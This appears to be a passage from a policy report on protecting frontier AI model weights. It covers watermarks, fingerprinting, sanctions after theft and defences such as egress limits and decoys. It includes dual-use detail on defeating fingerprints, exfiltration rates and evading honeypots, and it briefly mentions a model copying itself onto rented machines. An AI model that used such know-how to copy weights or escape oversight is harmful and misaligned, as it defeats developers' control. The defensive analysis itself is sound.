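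Security teams often identify a copied file by its hash, a short code calculated from the contents. This rarely helps with weights because, as *Training Leaves Traces* (2026) notes, any change to the weights changes the hash. A useful test has to work on modified copies because a thief has ordinary reasons to change the weights, such as fine-tuning the model to stop it refusing requests or storing the weights less precisely to run it on fewer chips.

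### A watermark that records time and place

Brown and colleagues tested a watermark that would let a developer find out when and where a stolen copy had been in use. Its 128-bit message records the time and the data centre or server. Later changes to the weights may garble some bits, so an error-correcting code adds 64 check bits, enough to repair up to seven errors.

The developer then picks weights at random from one layer of the model and nudges each one slightly up or down to spell out the bits. If R is the number of weights picked and σ is the typical spread of the layer's weights, the size of each nudge is:

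nudge = 6σ / √R

With 10,000 weights, each nudge is only 6% of the weights' standard deviation (σ), so nobody could spot it in a single weight. But the developer knows which weights it picked and which way it nudged them, so it can add up the nudges across all of them. If all 10,000 weights carry the same bit, the nudges total 600σ, while the random variation in the total is about 100σ.

The last step protects the mark from fine-tuning, which moves the weights in directions that improve the model's predictions. Brown and colleagues estimated that direction from a single batch of ordinary text and removed any part of the watermark that pointed the same way. Fine-tuning should then move the weights mostly at right angles to the mark and leave it largely intact.

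Computing the watermark took 0.1 seconds on one data-centre chip, with the weights and text already loaded. Brown and colleagues then fine-tuned the model on 1.2 million tokens, using learning rates (which control how far each step moves the weights) that spanned a hundredfold range. Fewer than 3% of the bits flipped, and the error-correcting code recovered the whole message. At 3%, a 128-bit message with 64 check bits would contain about six errors, just within what the code can correct.

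Because marking a model takes few resources, a developer could give the copy on each server its own mark and change it often. Investigators could then use a recovered copy to identify which server it was stolen from and in which week, even if the theft was discovered after the company had deleted its logs.

However, this was a mild test. Brown and colleagues used more than 800 times as much training to repair one of their compressed models, and a thief might do the same. They marked only one layer and assumed that others would behave similarly. They report no test of the mark after the heavy compression they expect thieves to use, and they did not test it against deliberate attempts to remove it.

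A watermark described in *SEAL* (2025) holds up to 1,024 bits. When the tester had the weights, the average error rate was 0.95% after changes that included fine-tuning, less precise storage and merging with other models. People also make most of these changes for ordinary reasons. Lukas and colleagues (2022), cited in *Training Leaves Traces*, found that no watermark they surveyed reliably survived both fine-tuning and pruning, which deletes some of the weights. Newer designs may be sturdier, but a developer should not count on being able to read a watermark that a capable thief expects to find.

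### Comparing the weights themselves

A developer who has the suspect model's weights may not need a watermark. Training starts from random weights, and the finished weights still depend on them. *Independence Tests for Language Models* (Zhu, Ahmed et al., 2025) uses this dependence to test whether two models started from the same random weights.

Each layer of a model contains thousands of units, and each unit has its own row of weights. One of their tests pairs every unit in the first model with the most similar unit in the second. If one model descends from the other, unit 1 should pair with unit 1, unit 2 with unit 2, and so on. If the models are unrelated, the pairs come out in random order. Even with ten units, random pairing would produce a perfect match about once in 3.6 million attempts.

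Zhu and colleagues compared 21 models that share the architecture of Meta's 7-billion-weight Llama, and their tests identified all 69 related pairs among the 210 possible. One model was a copy of Llama 2 that its developers had trained on another 750 billion tokens, more than a third of the amount used to train Llama 2 itself, and the tests still matched it unmistakably to Llama 2.

A distilled model's weights would not match the original's, because its training starts from its own random weights. If a rival company's weights do match, the company therefore can't explain the match by saying it only imitated the original.

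The researchers also examined Miqu, the Mistral model that leaked in 2024, and confirmed that it descended from Meta's Llama 2. Such a test can establish a model's ancestry from the files alone, but it can't show how the files got out or who uploaded them.

A thief who knows how the pairing test works can defeat it, so Zhu and colleagues built a second test that is harder to fool but lacks the first one's exact guarantee about false alarms. Its results on the 141 unrelated pairs looked like chance, and it still flagged every related pair. It also still worked when they replaced any one of 32 parts of a model with a newly trained substitute. They call this simulated thief "strong-ish", which seems fair, since nobody can list everything a real one might try.

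Other weight comparisons also do well against ordinary changes. Shao, Li and colleagues (2025), in *SoK*, tested eight fingerprinting methods on 149 models, including seven base models and many modified versions of them. With each method set to raise a false alarm on 1% of unrelated models, the two best methods, which both worked directly on the weights, caught 94% and 99% of the copies. The four methods that used only a model's answers caught between 23% and 36%. The largest model tested had 14 billion weights, so these figures may not apply to frontier models.

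### Secret phrases and marked answers

Most companies that sell access to a model don't let customers see the weights. A developer can prepare for this by training its model to give a particular reply to a secret phrase. The developer can then type the phrase into a suspicious service and look for the reply, which an unrelated model would be very unlikely to give by chance. Banerjee suggests this as one of many ways to recognise a stolen model if a state published it or sold access to it.

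*Language Model Fingerprinting Requires Rethinking Watermark Teachers* (Hwang, Nasery and colleagues, 2026) points out that changes to the model or its settings can alter the reply enough to prevent an exact match, and that an odd question with an odd answer may attract attention. Developers also need a supply of secret phrases, because once they use one in public to prove their case, anyone else running a copy can block it.

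The developer could instead train the model to favour certain tokens whenever it answers on a chosen subject or in a chosen language, such as French. A secret key and the preceding text determine which tokens are on the favoured list at each point. To test a suspect, the developer asks many questions in French and counts the favoured tokens in the answers. If the answers contain L tokens, G of them favoured, and the list covers a share γ of the vocabulary, the score is:

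z = (G − γL) / √(γ(1 − γ)L)

Suppose the list covers a quarter of the vocabulary and the answers contain 1,000 tokens. An unmarked model should use about 250 favoured tokens. If the suspect uses 350, the score is 7.3, which an unmarked model would reach less than once in a billion tests.

A strong mark makes the model worse. Hwang and colleagues repeated an earlier experiment that had marked the French answers of an 8-billion-parameter Llama model. The model's accuracy on French test questions fell only slightly, from 64% to 61%. But the average score an AI judge gave its French stories fell from 7.76 to 3.73, a drop few companies would accept in a product they sell in France.

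One solution is to mark fewer tokens and ask the suspect model more questions. The watermark favours a token only when the model already gives it nearly as high a probability as its first choice, so the marked answers read more naturally. Each answer contains less evidence of the watermark, but the developer can combine the evidence from many answers. This method gave a better balance between detection and text quality on several models.

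### Recognising a model that carries no mark

A developer that never trained a phrase or pattern into the stolen model can still ask the suspect model and its own model the same questions and see how often they agree. Any two good models will agree on easy questions, so the developer needs to know how much agreement is normal. *Model Provenance Testing for Large Language Models* (2025) therefore also measures how often unrelated models of similar ability agree with the developer's model. If the suspect agrees with the developer's model much more often than the unrelated models do, the two probably share an origin.

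Models often choose among several likely words at random, so even two identical copies can give different answers. In *From Textual Outputs to Probabilistic Signatures*, Yang, Liang and colleagues (2026) reduce this problem by calculating the probability that the developer's model and several unrelated models each assign to every token in the suspect model's answers. A small neural network, trained to compare these patterns, estimates whether the suspect is closer to the developer's model than to the others.

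They tried this on copies of six models with between 7 billion and 20 billion weights, asking each suspect model about 20 questions. At a 3% false alarm rate, the method caught 89% to 93% of the copies of three reasoning models, which write out their reasoning at length before they answer. For the three standard models, it caught 54%, 87% and 100%. Fine-tuned and merged copies were harder to recognise than copies that ran with new instructions or less precise weights. These results are much better than those of the older methods that Shao and colleagues tested, although the models and false alarm rates were different.

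A false alarm rate of 3% is too high for a wide search. If a developer checks 1,000 services and one of them is running its stolen model, the test will probably find that one but will also flag about 30 innocent services. Yang and colleagues recommend treating a match as supporting evidence, not definitive proof.

*Blackbox Model Provenance via Palimpsestic Membership Inference* (Kuditipudi, Huang and colleagues, 2025) describes a test with far fewer false alarms. Language models remember text from late in their training slightly better than text from early on, so the developer checks whether the suspect model predicts the later text from the developer's own training run better. Developers usually shuffle their training text at random, so an unrelated model's predictions should not depend on that order. The developer can therefore calculate exactly how often an unrelated model would produce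 the same result by chance.

The researchers tested more than 40 fine-tuned versions of two families of open models, Pythia and OLMo. In all but six cases, the probability of getting such a result by chance was at most one in 100 million. Three of the weakest results came from models that had become much worse at predicting text, so a thief who escaped detection in the same way would have a poorer model.

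The test's main drawback is that it needs a lot of text, because the effect is tiny. Kuditipudi and colleagues used about 100,000 tokens for each Pythia model and 5 million for each OLMo model. A developer could test a handful of suspects this way, perhaps after a less demanding test had narrowed the list, but whoever runs the service might notice the unusual traffic. The developer also needs a record of the order in which its model saw the text.

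Even a certain match doesn't prove that anyone stole the weights. The suspect may be a reseller that passes customers' questions to the developer's service and presents the answers as its own. *One Token Is Enough* (2026) examined 165 models offered through OpenRouter, a marketplace for access to AI models, and found that a flagship model sold under a company's own brand gave answers indistinguishable from those of an openly available Qwen model. To check for reselling, the developer could send the suspect distinctive questions and search its own logs for them. If they appear, the developer can close the reseller's account, but if they don't, the suspect may have its own copy.

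### When the thief tries to hide the copy

Most of these figures come from models modified for ordinary reasons. *Are Robust LLM Fingerprints Adversarially Robust?* (Nasery, Contente and colleagues, 2025) instead simulates a thief who runs a copy as a service and wants to avoid recognition. The thief has the weights and full knowledge of how the fingerprints work, but not the developer's secrets.

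Researchers attacked ten fingerprints that developers can check using only a model's answers, most of them based on secret phrases. Eight failed every check. Of the other two, one failed 94% of the time and the other, a statistical mark in the answers, failed 65% of the time, while the model stayed useful to its customers.

This suggests that Banerjee was too optimistic in saying a developer could "easily" recognise its model, at least when the thief is careful. But it doesn't show that every method fails, because the ten methods did not include the tests by Kuditipudi and colleagues or by Yang and colleagues. Yang and colleagues say that thieves who adapt to their test are a subject for future work. A thief would also have to defeat every method the developer tries, including any kept secret. Still, failing to find a match is only weak evidence that a service isn't using the stolen model.

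Many thieves won't be careful. In 2024 a student group at Stanford released a model, Llama3-V, without saying that it came from MiniCPM, a Chinese model. According to Nasery and colleagues, members of the public used fingerprints in Llama3-V's answers to expose the copying, and the group withdrew the model.

### Which thieves a developer could trace

Every method needs something to test, such as accessible weights, a service that accepts queries or, in a few experiments, text the model generated. The developer also has to know where to look. Shao and colleagues do not study how to find suspect models, but they mention that a developer might notice one with similar abilities or a similar size.

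Tracing works best when a leaker publishes the weights, because the developer can then use the strongest tests. *modelDNA* (Bin Adil and Aamir, 2026) presents a tool that reads only 100 to 300 megabytes of a published model, compared with about 15 gigabytes for a full download of a model with 7 billion weights. In a small trial, it identified the correct parent of all 13 models descended from one in its database, with no false matches. A developer could run such a tool regularly on sites where people share models, but it would only find copies that anyone can already download.

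A watermark could also help identify the source of a leak. Mistral knew that its leaked model Miqu had come from an employee of one of its customers. A developer with hundreds of customers holding copies might be able to trace a leak to one of them only if it had marked each copy differently.

When a developer asks an extortionist for sample weights as proof of the theft, it can request the ones that carry the watermark. It may then learn which server the copy came from before deciding how to reply. If the thief sells the model secretly, the developer has much less to examine unless a buyer comes forward.

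If a company sells access to a stolen model, anyone with an account can query it, including the developer. But the developer can't query a model that a rival uses only for its own research, and would need an informant or a court order that let an expert inspect the rival's weights. If the rival had used the stolen model only to train a new one, comparing the new model's weights with the original's would not reveal the theft.

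If a criminal, or a model that had copied itself, ran the weights on rented machines, the cloud company could in principle check the machines' memory for the developer's fingerprint. But customers expect the company not to look there, and confidential computing would make the check harder.

Tracing is least useful against a state that uses the model in secret. An intelligence agency can run the stolen model on its own isolated machines, where the developer cannot query it or compare its weights with the original.

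If the state published text written by the model, such as propaganda, that text might give the developer a little evidence of the theft. Kuditipudi and colleagues tested a way to recognise a model from its writing alone. They retrained copies of the model on the last part of its training text in a different order, then checked whether the original assigned the writing a higher probability than the copies did. With 640 tokens from a 7-billion-weight model, the typical result would arise by chance about one time in 700, though individual results varied widely. Each copy repeated roughly 1% of the training, which would cost about $1 million per copy for a model that cost $100 million. In experiments with much smaller models, the method stopped working after the model was fine-tuned on about 1% as many documents as it was originally trained on.

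A defector or a friendly intelligence service might also obtain the state's copy of the weights. If the watermark survived, the developer could then learn, perhaps years after the theft, when the thief took the weights and from which server.

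## Sanctions, prosecutions and deterrence after a theft is attributed

A watermark may show which server a stolen model came from, but it doesn't identify the thief. Someone still has to establish who carried out the theft with enough confidence to act, and a court or government then has to impose a penalty. Punishing the thief won't destroy the copy, but it might deter others if they expect to be punished too.

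### When a penalty outweighs the gain

A thief who weighs costs against benefits should leave the weights alone if:

expected gain < chance of being identified × penalty

Deterrence depends on a thief's chance of being punished, which is lower than the chance of being identified because governments don't punish every thief they identify. In an example with invented numbers, a company expects to gain $140 million from a rival's weights and would lose $500 million if a government punished it. Victims discover 60% of such thefts, investigators name the thief in half of those cases, and the government punishes half of the thieves named. The chance of punishment is 0.6 × 0.5 × 0.5, or 15%, so the expected penalty is $75 million. This is less than the expected gain, so the company still expects to profit from the theft.

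| Change | Thefts discovered | Thief named, if discovered | Thief punished, if named | Expected penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 60% | 50% | 50% | $75 million |
| Victims discover every theft | 100% | 50% | 50% | $125 million |
| Investigators name every thief they look for | 60% | 100% | 50% | $150 million |
| The government punishes every thief they name | 60% | 50% | 100% | $150 million |

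Late detection raises the share of thefts discovered and, if the logs are still intact, can make thieves easier to name. It does not make a government willing to punish them. The expected penalty depends on the chances of discovery, attribution and punishment multiplied together, so one very low chance keeps it low even when the other two are high. If the government never acts, discovering every theft deters nobody. In this example, even perfect detection would leave the expected penalty below the gain.

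An alarm that comes in time also lowers the thief's expected gain. If alarms stop 58% of thefts before the copy is complete, as in the earlier example of a fast connection, the expected gain falls from $140 million to about $59 million. The theft then no longer pays, even with the original 15% chance of punishment, provided that thieves who fail are as likely to be punished as those who succeed.

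The formula assumes that thieves know these chances and care about a penalty that may be years away. It also works badly for states, whose gains are hard to express in money. A government that thought the weights were worth $1 billion would take them even if a $500 million penalty were certain.

### Naming the thief

Investigators usually attribute an intrusion by comparing it with earlier ones. Hackers reuse software, rent servers from the same places and keep regular working hours. An intelligence agency may also have intercepted messages or a source inside the group. This evidence can mislead, because intruders can plant false clues. The hackers who disrupted the 2018 Winter Olympics in South Korea imitated North Korean code, but the United States later charged Russian military officers with the attack.

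The strength of evidence a government needs depends on what it wants to do with it. A criminal conviction requires proof beyond reasonable doubt, in open court, while sanctions require much less. Just Security's *From Diagnosis to Deterrence*, an article on the American response to distillation, explains that officials base sanctions on records they don't disclose, which often include classified intelligence. Keeping the records secret protects the sources, but it makes the accusation harder for other countries to check and easier for the accused to deny.

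A developer that discovers a theft late can supply some of this evidence, such as access logs and a copy of the intruder's software, but it usually can't show which government, if any, the intruder worked for.

### Sanctions, charges and court orders

The Entity List is the American government's list of foreign parties that need a licence to receive certain exports. In November 2026 the Commerce Department added seven companies in Singapore, Malaysia and Thailand, most of them connected to the company Megaspeed. According to Bot Mutiny's *Megaspeed Added to U.S. Entity List by Commerce* (2026), the seven now need a licence for every item covered by American export rules, and officials will presume that applications should be denied. The department cited a "significant risk" that the companies would divert advanced chips to unauthorised users, but did not say they had done so. A committee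 from several departments made the decision and did not need a court's approval.

The U.S. government was still slow to add Megaspeed entities to its export blacklist. Investigators opened the case in 2024, according to ChinaTechNews' *U.S. Adds Alibaba-Linked Firm and Megaspeed Entities to Export Blacklist* (2026). Nvidia put Megaspeed on its own "no-sell" list in June 2025, well over a year before the government acted.

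An asset freeze blocks any property the target holds within American jurisdiction and bars Americans from dealing with it. The Protecting American Intellectual Property Act, signed in January 2023, allows freezes among other penalties for foreign parties involved in significant thefts of American trade secrets. Once the president identifies such a company in a report to Congress, the act requires him to impose at least five measures from a list. But the government decides whom to identify, and it did not use the act for three years.

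The first targets, in February 2026, were the Russian hacking-tool broker Sergey Zelenyuk, his company Operation Zero and an affiliate in the United Arab Emirates (King & Spalding's *U.S. Sanctions Foreign Companies and Executive for Brokering Trade Secrets* (2026)). The case involved the theft and resale of secret American hacking tools, according to Baker McKenzie's *US Sanctions Russian Zero Day Exploit Broker for Theft of Trade Secrets*. The sanctions could make future sales harder but could not recover copies already sold.

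A developer can also sue under trade-secret law and ask for an injunction, a court order to stop using the stolen material. The best-known example in a related industry is the lawsuit that Waymo, Google's sister company for self-driving cars, brought against Uber. Engineer Anthony Levandowski downloaded about 14,000 files from Google's self-driving project in December 2015, then left and later joined Uber. Waymo became suspicious a year after the download, partly because a supplier accidentally copied it on an email showing a circuit board similar to its own. In May 2017 a judge ordered Uber to return the files and keep Levandowski away from its work on laser sensors. Uber denied using the secrets but settled in 2018 for shares worth about $245 million.

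The discovery came late, but the remedy was substantial because Uber was an American company with a great deal to lose by disobeying a judge. A court could treat an American AI company holding stolen weights in much the same way, but would have little power over a foreign laboratory. The law firm Foley & Lardner's guide *What Every Multinational Should Know About … The First Use of Economic Sanctions* says that lawsuits and prosecutions often fall short when the thieves or those who benefit are overseas.

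### The prosecution of Linwei Ding

American police could arrest Linwei Ding, a software engineer at Google. Between May 2022 and April 2023, Ding copied thousands of pages of confidential material about Google's AI supercomputers to a personal account. According to the indictment, Google found the uploads at the end of December 2023, when it searched its records of Ding's network activity after learning that he had presented a Chinese start-up to investors as its chief executive. By then he had also downloaded the files to a personal computer.

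Google detected the theft about 19 months late, but it had kept the logs, and police arrested Ding only a couple of months later, in March 2024. A jury convicted him in January 2026 on seven counts of economic espionage and seven of trade-secret theft, according to the Department of Justice's *Former Google Engineer Found Guilty of Economic Espionage*. Each espionage count carried a maximum sentence of 15 years, and each theft count 10. A Google vice president said in Information Age's *Google engineer guilty of stealing AI secrets* that the verdict sent "a clear message that stealing trade secrets has serious consequences".

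In August the judge threw out Ding's espionage convictions and upheld the rest. According to Law360's *Ex-Google Engineer Wins Partial Acquittal After IP Theft Trial*, the judge considered the theft "ad hoc, disorganized and feeble" and the evidence insufficient to prove intentional collusion with the Chinese government. On 1 September the judge sentenced Ding to one day less than a year in prison, two years of supervised release, nearly $190,000 in restitution and a $2,500 fine (Miller (2026), in *Former Google engineer sentenced to US prison for stealing AI trade secrets*). Ding is appealing.

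In October the State Department imposed sanctions on five Chinese entities connected with the case. They included the company Ding founded, an investment firm called MiraclePlus that backs Chinese start-ups, and two of MiraclePlus's funds. China Money Network's *US Sanctions Five Chinese Entities Involved in Theft of Google Trade Secrets* (2026) reports that Americans may no longer invest in them or buy significant amounts of their shares or debt. The Treasury added them to a list for sanctions short of a full asset freeze.

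More than four years passed between the first upload and the sentence. If the files had been model weights, the model would have been out of date long before the trial ended. The prosecution may still deter other engineers, who would not want to risk prison and a well-paid career for a start-up that might fail. The case did little to penalize companies or governments that recruit such engineers. The sanctions on MiraclePlus may matter more to them, because investors who lose access to American money have a reason to ask where a founder's technology came from.

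The case also shows how hard it can be to prove a link to a state. Google knew who had taken the files, had the logs and helped win a conviction, but the evidence did not satisfy the judge that Ding had colluded with the Chinese government.

### Public accusations over distillation

No government has yet had to decide how to punish a confirmed theft of frontier model weights. The closest recent case is distillation, for which the United States has named the companies it holds responsible.

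In February 2026 Anthropic accused three Chinese companies, DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, of using roughly 24,000 fraudulent accounts for 16 million exchanges with Claude. On 23 April Michael Kratsios, director of the White House science office, accused foreign entities "principally based in China" of "deliberate, industrial-scale campaigns" to distil American models. He made the accusation in a memorandum, NSTM-4, which also promised to share information with AI companies and "explore a range of measures" to hold the culprits accountable. NSTM-4 named no company, and IAPS's *AI Distillation Attacks*, a think-tank policy memo, criticises it for not specifying how the government would enforce anything. The Chinese embassy called the accusation "pure slander", according to PC Gamer's *White House's claim that China is engaged in deliberate, industrial-scale campaigns*.

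The day before, the House Foreign Affairs Committee had voted 43 to 0 for the Deterring American AI Model Theft Act. The bill would give the government 180 days to identify the foreign companies that had conducted such campaigns and whoever had supplied their fraudulent accounts. The government would publish the names, and officials would then vote on whether to add them to the Entity List. The president could also choose to freeze their assets.

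Just Security describes that discretion as a strength. A president who can choose when to impose a sanction can offer to withhold it if the company stops, which would be impossible if the penalty were automatic. The argument makes sense if the threat is credible. But the president can also choose to do nothing, and companies can learn to expect inaction.

In June a panel of officials from several departments approved adding DeepSeek and more than 100 other Chinese companies to the Entity List. The Trump administration held off on listing them to avoid friction with Beijing, according to Stan (2026), *US holds off blacklisting DeepSeek and 100-plus Chinese firms*. In July a senior White House official publicly accused Moonshot of covertly distilling Anthropic's Fable to build Kimi K3, according to Johnson (2026), *White House accuses Chinese company of distilling Anthropic’s Fable*.

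On 8 September the NSA, CISA and the FBI issued a joint advisory that went much further than NSTM-4. It accused DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI of extracting billions of tokens from American models since at least late 2024. It also listed which models each company had targeted and how it had disguised its requests, according to The Next Web's *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms*. Defense One's *China is trying to steal US AI models' secrets, intel agencies warn* (2026) reports that the agencies thought the Chinese government was likely aware of the campaigns.

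No penalty for distillation seems to have followed. In mid-October Zhou (2026), in *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models*, found that the government had not put any of the companies on the Entity List for distillation. A month later Hansen (2026), in *The Case for Distillation Regulation in the AI Race*, was still urging Congress to pass the bill and officials to use the list. In November the government did list a Singaporean subsidiary of Alibaba, one of the six companies, but it cited the risk of chip diversion.

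Chinese developers have nevertheless run into trouble, mostly because they have lost access to resources they need. Anthropic, for example, has stopped users from editing earlier parts of a conversation to extract the model's reasoning. On 19 November a new rule began to restrict Chinese companies' use of American chips in overseas data centres. The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026) cites people familiar with the matter as saying that Z.AI's next flagship model is late, partly because of better safeguards against distillation. Moonshot expects the gap between its major releases to grow from six months to a year or more if it loses all its overseas computing.

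These accounts come from anonymous sources, and Z.AI released a smaller model that week that it says matches much larger ones. But if the accounts are right, refusing access has slowed distillation more than naming the companies responsible. After a weight theft, the developer can no longer refuse access, though the government could still try to deny the thief chips.

### Why weight theft might bring a stronger response

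Laws against theft don't fit distillation well. Sokhansanj (2026), in *Responding to AI Distillation Without Panic*, points out that a distiller mostly collects answers that anyone with an account could get, so the developer would struggle to show that those answers were a trade secret. AI companies also routinely distil one another's models. Elon Musk admitted in court that xAI had distilled OpenAI's models.

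Copying weights from a guarded server is legally simpler than distillation. The weights are secret and valuable, so an outsider who breaks in and copies them would probably violate both trade-secret law and the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main American law against hacking. The government could also use the Protecting American Intellectual Property Act. IAPS wants Congress to amend the model theft bill so that distillation counts as trade-secret theft under that act, but weight theft should already count.

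An employee who steals weights is harder to prosecute under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act than an outsider. In *Van Buren v. United States* (2021), the Supreme Court held that people do not violate the law by accessing parts of a system they are allowed to enter, whatever their purpose. An engineer with permission to read the weights might therefore not break it by copying them for a competitor. Trade-secret law would still apply, but it protects only information that the owner has made reasonable efforts to keep secret, so lax security could weaken the developer's case.

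A clearer crime would also make it easier to win allies' support. But the administration held off in June because of its relationship with Beijing, which would be just as delicate after a weight theft. China can also retaliate. On 22 June it announced restrictions on 56 American entities, probably because the Pentagon had added Alibaba, Baidu and Tencent to its list of Chinese military companies two weeks earlier, according to Arnold & Porter's *China Imposes Export Control and Government Procurement Restrictions on Designated U.S. Companies* (2026).

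### Whether penalties change what states do

The most encouraging precedent is a 2015 agreement between the United States and China. In 2014 the United States charged five Chinese army officers with hacking American companies, and in the summer of 2015 officials told reporters they were preparing sanctions on Chinese firms. That September, Presidents Obama and Xi agreed that neither government would conduct or knowingly support hacking to steal trade secrets for the benefit of its companies.

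FireEye reported in June 2016 that successful intrusions into companies by groups based in China had fallen sharply, but that the decline began in mid-2014, more than a year before the agreement. It thought that American charges and public exposure had contributed, along with Xi's reorganisation of the Chinese military, which may have brought freelance hacking by soldiers under control. It also found that the remaining groups had become more focused and harder to detect, so part of the apparent decline may have been due to better concealment.

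Others doubted that China had ever intended to stop. The security company CrowdStrike said within weeks that hackers linked to the Chinese government were still trying to get into its customers' networks, and that the first attempt had come the day after the agreement. By November 2018, Rob Joyce, a senior NSA official, was saying publicly that China was breaking the agreement. The evidence fits a real but temporary reduction. The threat of penalties probably contributed, but nobody can separate its effect from that of the military reforms with much confidence.

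The 2015 agreement offers some support for deterrence, because the United States had threatened sanctions but not yet imposed them, so the Chinese government had something to gain by agreeing. Just Security recommends a similar approach to distillation, starting with the Entity List and keeping asset freezes in reserve. Chinese AI companies also have more to lose than an army unit does, since many want foreign customers, investors and chips.

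The United States has already lost some of that leverage because the new chip rule applies to Chinese companies whether or not they have stolen anything. Threatening to cut off American chips won't deter a company that expects to lose them anyway. Offering to restore some access in return for restraint might work better, but it would conflict with the purpose of the chip controls.

There is also good reason to think that states accept the penalties and keep hacking. In March 2024 the Treasury imposed sanctions on Wuhan XRZ, a front company for China's Ministry of State Security, and two hackers connected with it. Prosecutors charged seven people, the State Department offered a reward, and Britain added its own sanctions. In August 2026 the NSA and FBI warned about another China-linked group attacking military targets and critical infrastructure (NSA (2026)). The penalties may have prevented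 some attacks, but they did not end attacks by China-linked groups. A government hacker who never travels abroad and keeps no money in American banks can ignore most penalties the United States can impose.

Sokhansanj suspects that sanctions would work better as punishment or a foreign policy tool than as a way to stop distillation. The same may be true of weight theft by a state, where the gain could be much larger than from distillation.

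Even full compliance with the 2015 agreement between the United States and China would not rule out all weight theft, because the agreement covered theft to help companies compete and left out ordinary spying, which both countries practise and neither has offered to give up. If China's intelligence services stole a model to write better hacking tools, they could argue that they had kept to the agreement. They would break it if they passed the same weights to a Chinese AI company, but the United States would have to find out about the transfer.

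## Placing defences before and during copying

A developer can't get a stolen model back and can't count on anyone punishing the thief, so it has good reason to put most of its effort into defences that act before or during copying. Some of these give a thief fewer ways to start copying. Others slow the copying down so that an alarm comes in time to stop it.

### Fewer copies and fewer people

Each copy of the weights gives a thief another target. Some developers still kept weights on researchers' laptops in May 2025, according to *Security*, a talk by Thiergart (2025), who co-leads an industry task force on SL5.

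At SL2, RAND asks companies to keep weights only on servers and either prevent stray copies or search for them regularly. At SL3, a company keeps the weights in a few centrally managed places, perhaps one for training, one for research and one for serving customers. Employees can't make another copy on their own. Each new full copy, for example to set up a new data centre, needs approval from several people, including a senior executive such as the head of security.

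SL3 also limits how many people can work with the weights. RAND suggests that at most 100 people should be able to run their own code on the weights through a channel that restricts output, at most 50 should have direct access on an isolated network, and at most 20 should be able to make copies. Everyone has to renew their permission periodically.

An example with invented numbers shows how much this could help. Suppose each employee has a 0.1% chance each year of becoming a thief or losing control of their account to one. If 1,000 employees can copy the weights, the chance that this happens to at least one of them in a year is 63%. If only 20 can, the chance is 2%. If two of those 20 have to approve every copy, theft requires this to happen to two of them, and the chance falls to about one in 5,000.

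The last figure assumes that the employees' risks are independent. An intruder who takes over the system that manages staff computers might control two accounts as easily as one. RAND addresses this problem in its rules for the software that guards the weights. At SL3, at least two people have to approve any change, with no emergency override. SL4 adds a wait of at least 24 hours, so that an intruder who controls several employees' computers can't propose and approve a change overnight.

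RAND's experts disagreed about how few people should have access to model weights. Some insisted that a company can't secure its weights without cutting that number to the low tens, while others thought such a cut unnecessary, impractical or unjustified. RAND thinks better interfaces would make the choice easier, because a researcher who can use the weights without reading them poses much less risk.

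### Interfaces that never hand over the full weights

Most people who work with a model don't need direct access to its weights. Customers need its answers, and researchers fine-tuning it need to send in examples and corrections. At SL3, RAND therefore recommends that even authorised users go through software that does these jobs without giving them that access.

A company could offer a short list of functions that its security team has checked. Customers would send text and receive text. For fine-tuning, one function would run the model on an example and return the results from its last layer, and another would pass corrections back through the model. These functions need careful design. RAND warns that a function returning a single weight may look harmless, but someone could call it repeatedly to copy the whole model.

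Researchers who need more freedom could run any code they like on a secure server that limits how much data comes out. RAND's example is a quota of 1 gigabyte a month for each researcher, with at most 50 accounts. At that rate, stealing a one-terabyte model through one account would take more than 83 years, but an intruder who controlled all 50 accounts could do it in 20 months.

Even 20 months may be too optimistic. RAND advises companies to allow for compressed or partial copies by assuming that a useful copy is at most a tenth of the stored size. On that assumption, the 50 accounts could take one such copy in two months. A limit on the accounts' combined output would prevent this. RAND suggests less than 1% of the model's size a year, which is under 10 gigabytes for a one-terabyte model. Fifty full quotas would come to 600 gigabytes a year, so the company would need much smaller quotas.

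RAND's third suggestion is a computer or network with no outside connections, in a room that no storage device can enter or leave. Engineers there could work with the weights however they liked. At SL5, training and most research that needs direct access to the weights would happen on a network like this. No more than 50 gigabytes a month could leave it by any route, and any device used to carry data out would hold at most a hundredth of the model. Nobody would work there alone.

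These defences hinder legitimate work. Popular tools for debugging a model or studying its internals read the weights directly. According to RAND, many existing ways of working meet none of its suggested standards, so researchers would have to change their tools or move into the isolated room.

### Decoy files

An intruder looking for weights has to search an unfamiliar network, so a company can plant a decoy, or honeypot, that attracts intruders but that no honest employee has a reason to touch. RAND's example is a fake copy of the weights on a poorly secured server that no employee is supposed to use. If anyone opens the files, the security team gets an alert.

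A good decoy can raise the alarm before the thief finds the real weights. In the earlier example of a theft over a fast connection, a decoy that caught half the thieves who got past the first two detectors would increase the chance of stopping the theft from 58% to 79%.

NVIDIA's *Defending AI Model Files from Unauthorized Access with Canaries* describes a different kind of decoy. Some AI software saves models in a format called Pickle, which can contain code that runs when someone loads the file. NVIDIA's researchers added code that looks up a unique internet address, and a monitoring service sends an alert when it detects the lookup. These decoys are easy to make, need almost no maintenance and cause few false alarms if they are put in the right place.

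The alert from NVIDIA's file can come later than the one from RAND's decoy. A thief might copy the file and open it only after leaving the network, by which time they could have stolen the real weights too. A thief who opened it on an offline computer would never set off the alert. The method also depends on Pickle, a risky file format. NVIDIA recommends safer formats, and a careful thief might be suspicious of a valuable model saved as a Pickle file.

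Decoys are also unlikely to catch an employee who already knows where the real weights are. RAND includes them at SL3 but notes that many experts think they don't work. Since they cost little, a company could reasonably use them anyway, as long as it doesn't treat a lack of alerts as evidence that nobody has broken in.

### Limits on outgoing data

Once a thief has reached the weights, the company can still slow the copying with an egress limit, which caps how much data can leave the systems that hold the weights in a given period. This helps protect weights because they are so large. If the cap is 10 gigabytes a day, a one-terabyte model takes at least 100 days to copy over the network. An egress limit would do little to protect a password or a page of source code, because any cap high enough for a business to operate would let those through.

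The cap works even if the thief controls every server behind it, provided the thief doesn't control whatever enforces the cap. At SL4, RAND therefore wants the limit built into the hardware, for example by using cables that can't carry more. The cap also works without anyone detecting the theft, since it slows all traffic equally.

The main drawback of a cap on outgoing data is that the company can't set it below what its customers need. Customers' questions don't count towards the cap because they are incoming data, and neither does any reasoning that isn't sent to them, but the answers do. If a company sends its customers a terabyte of text a day, its cap has to be at least that high, so a thief who used all of it could copy a one-terabyte model in a day.

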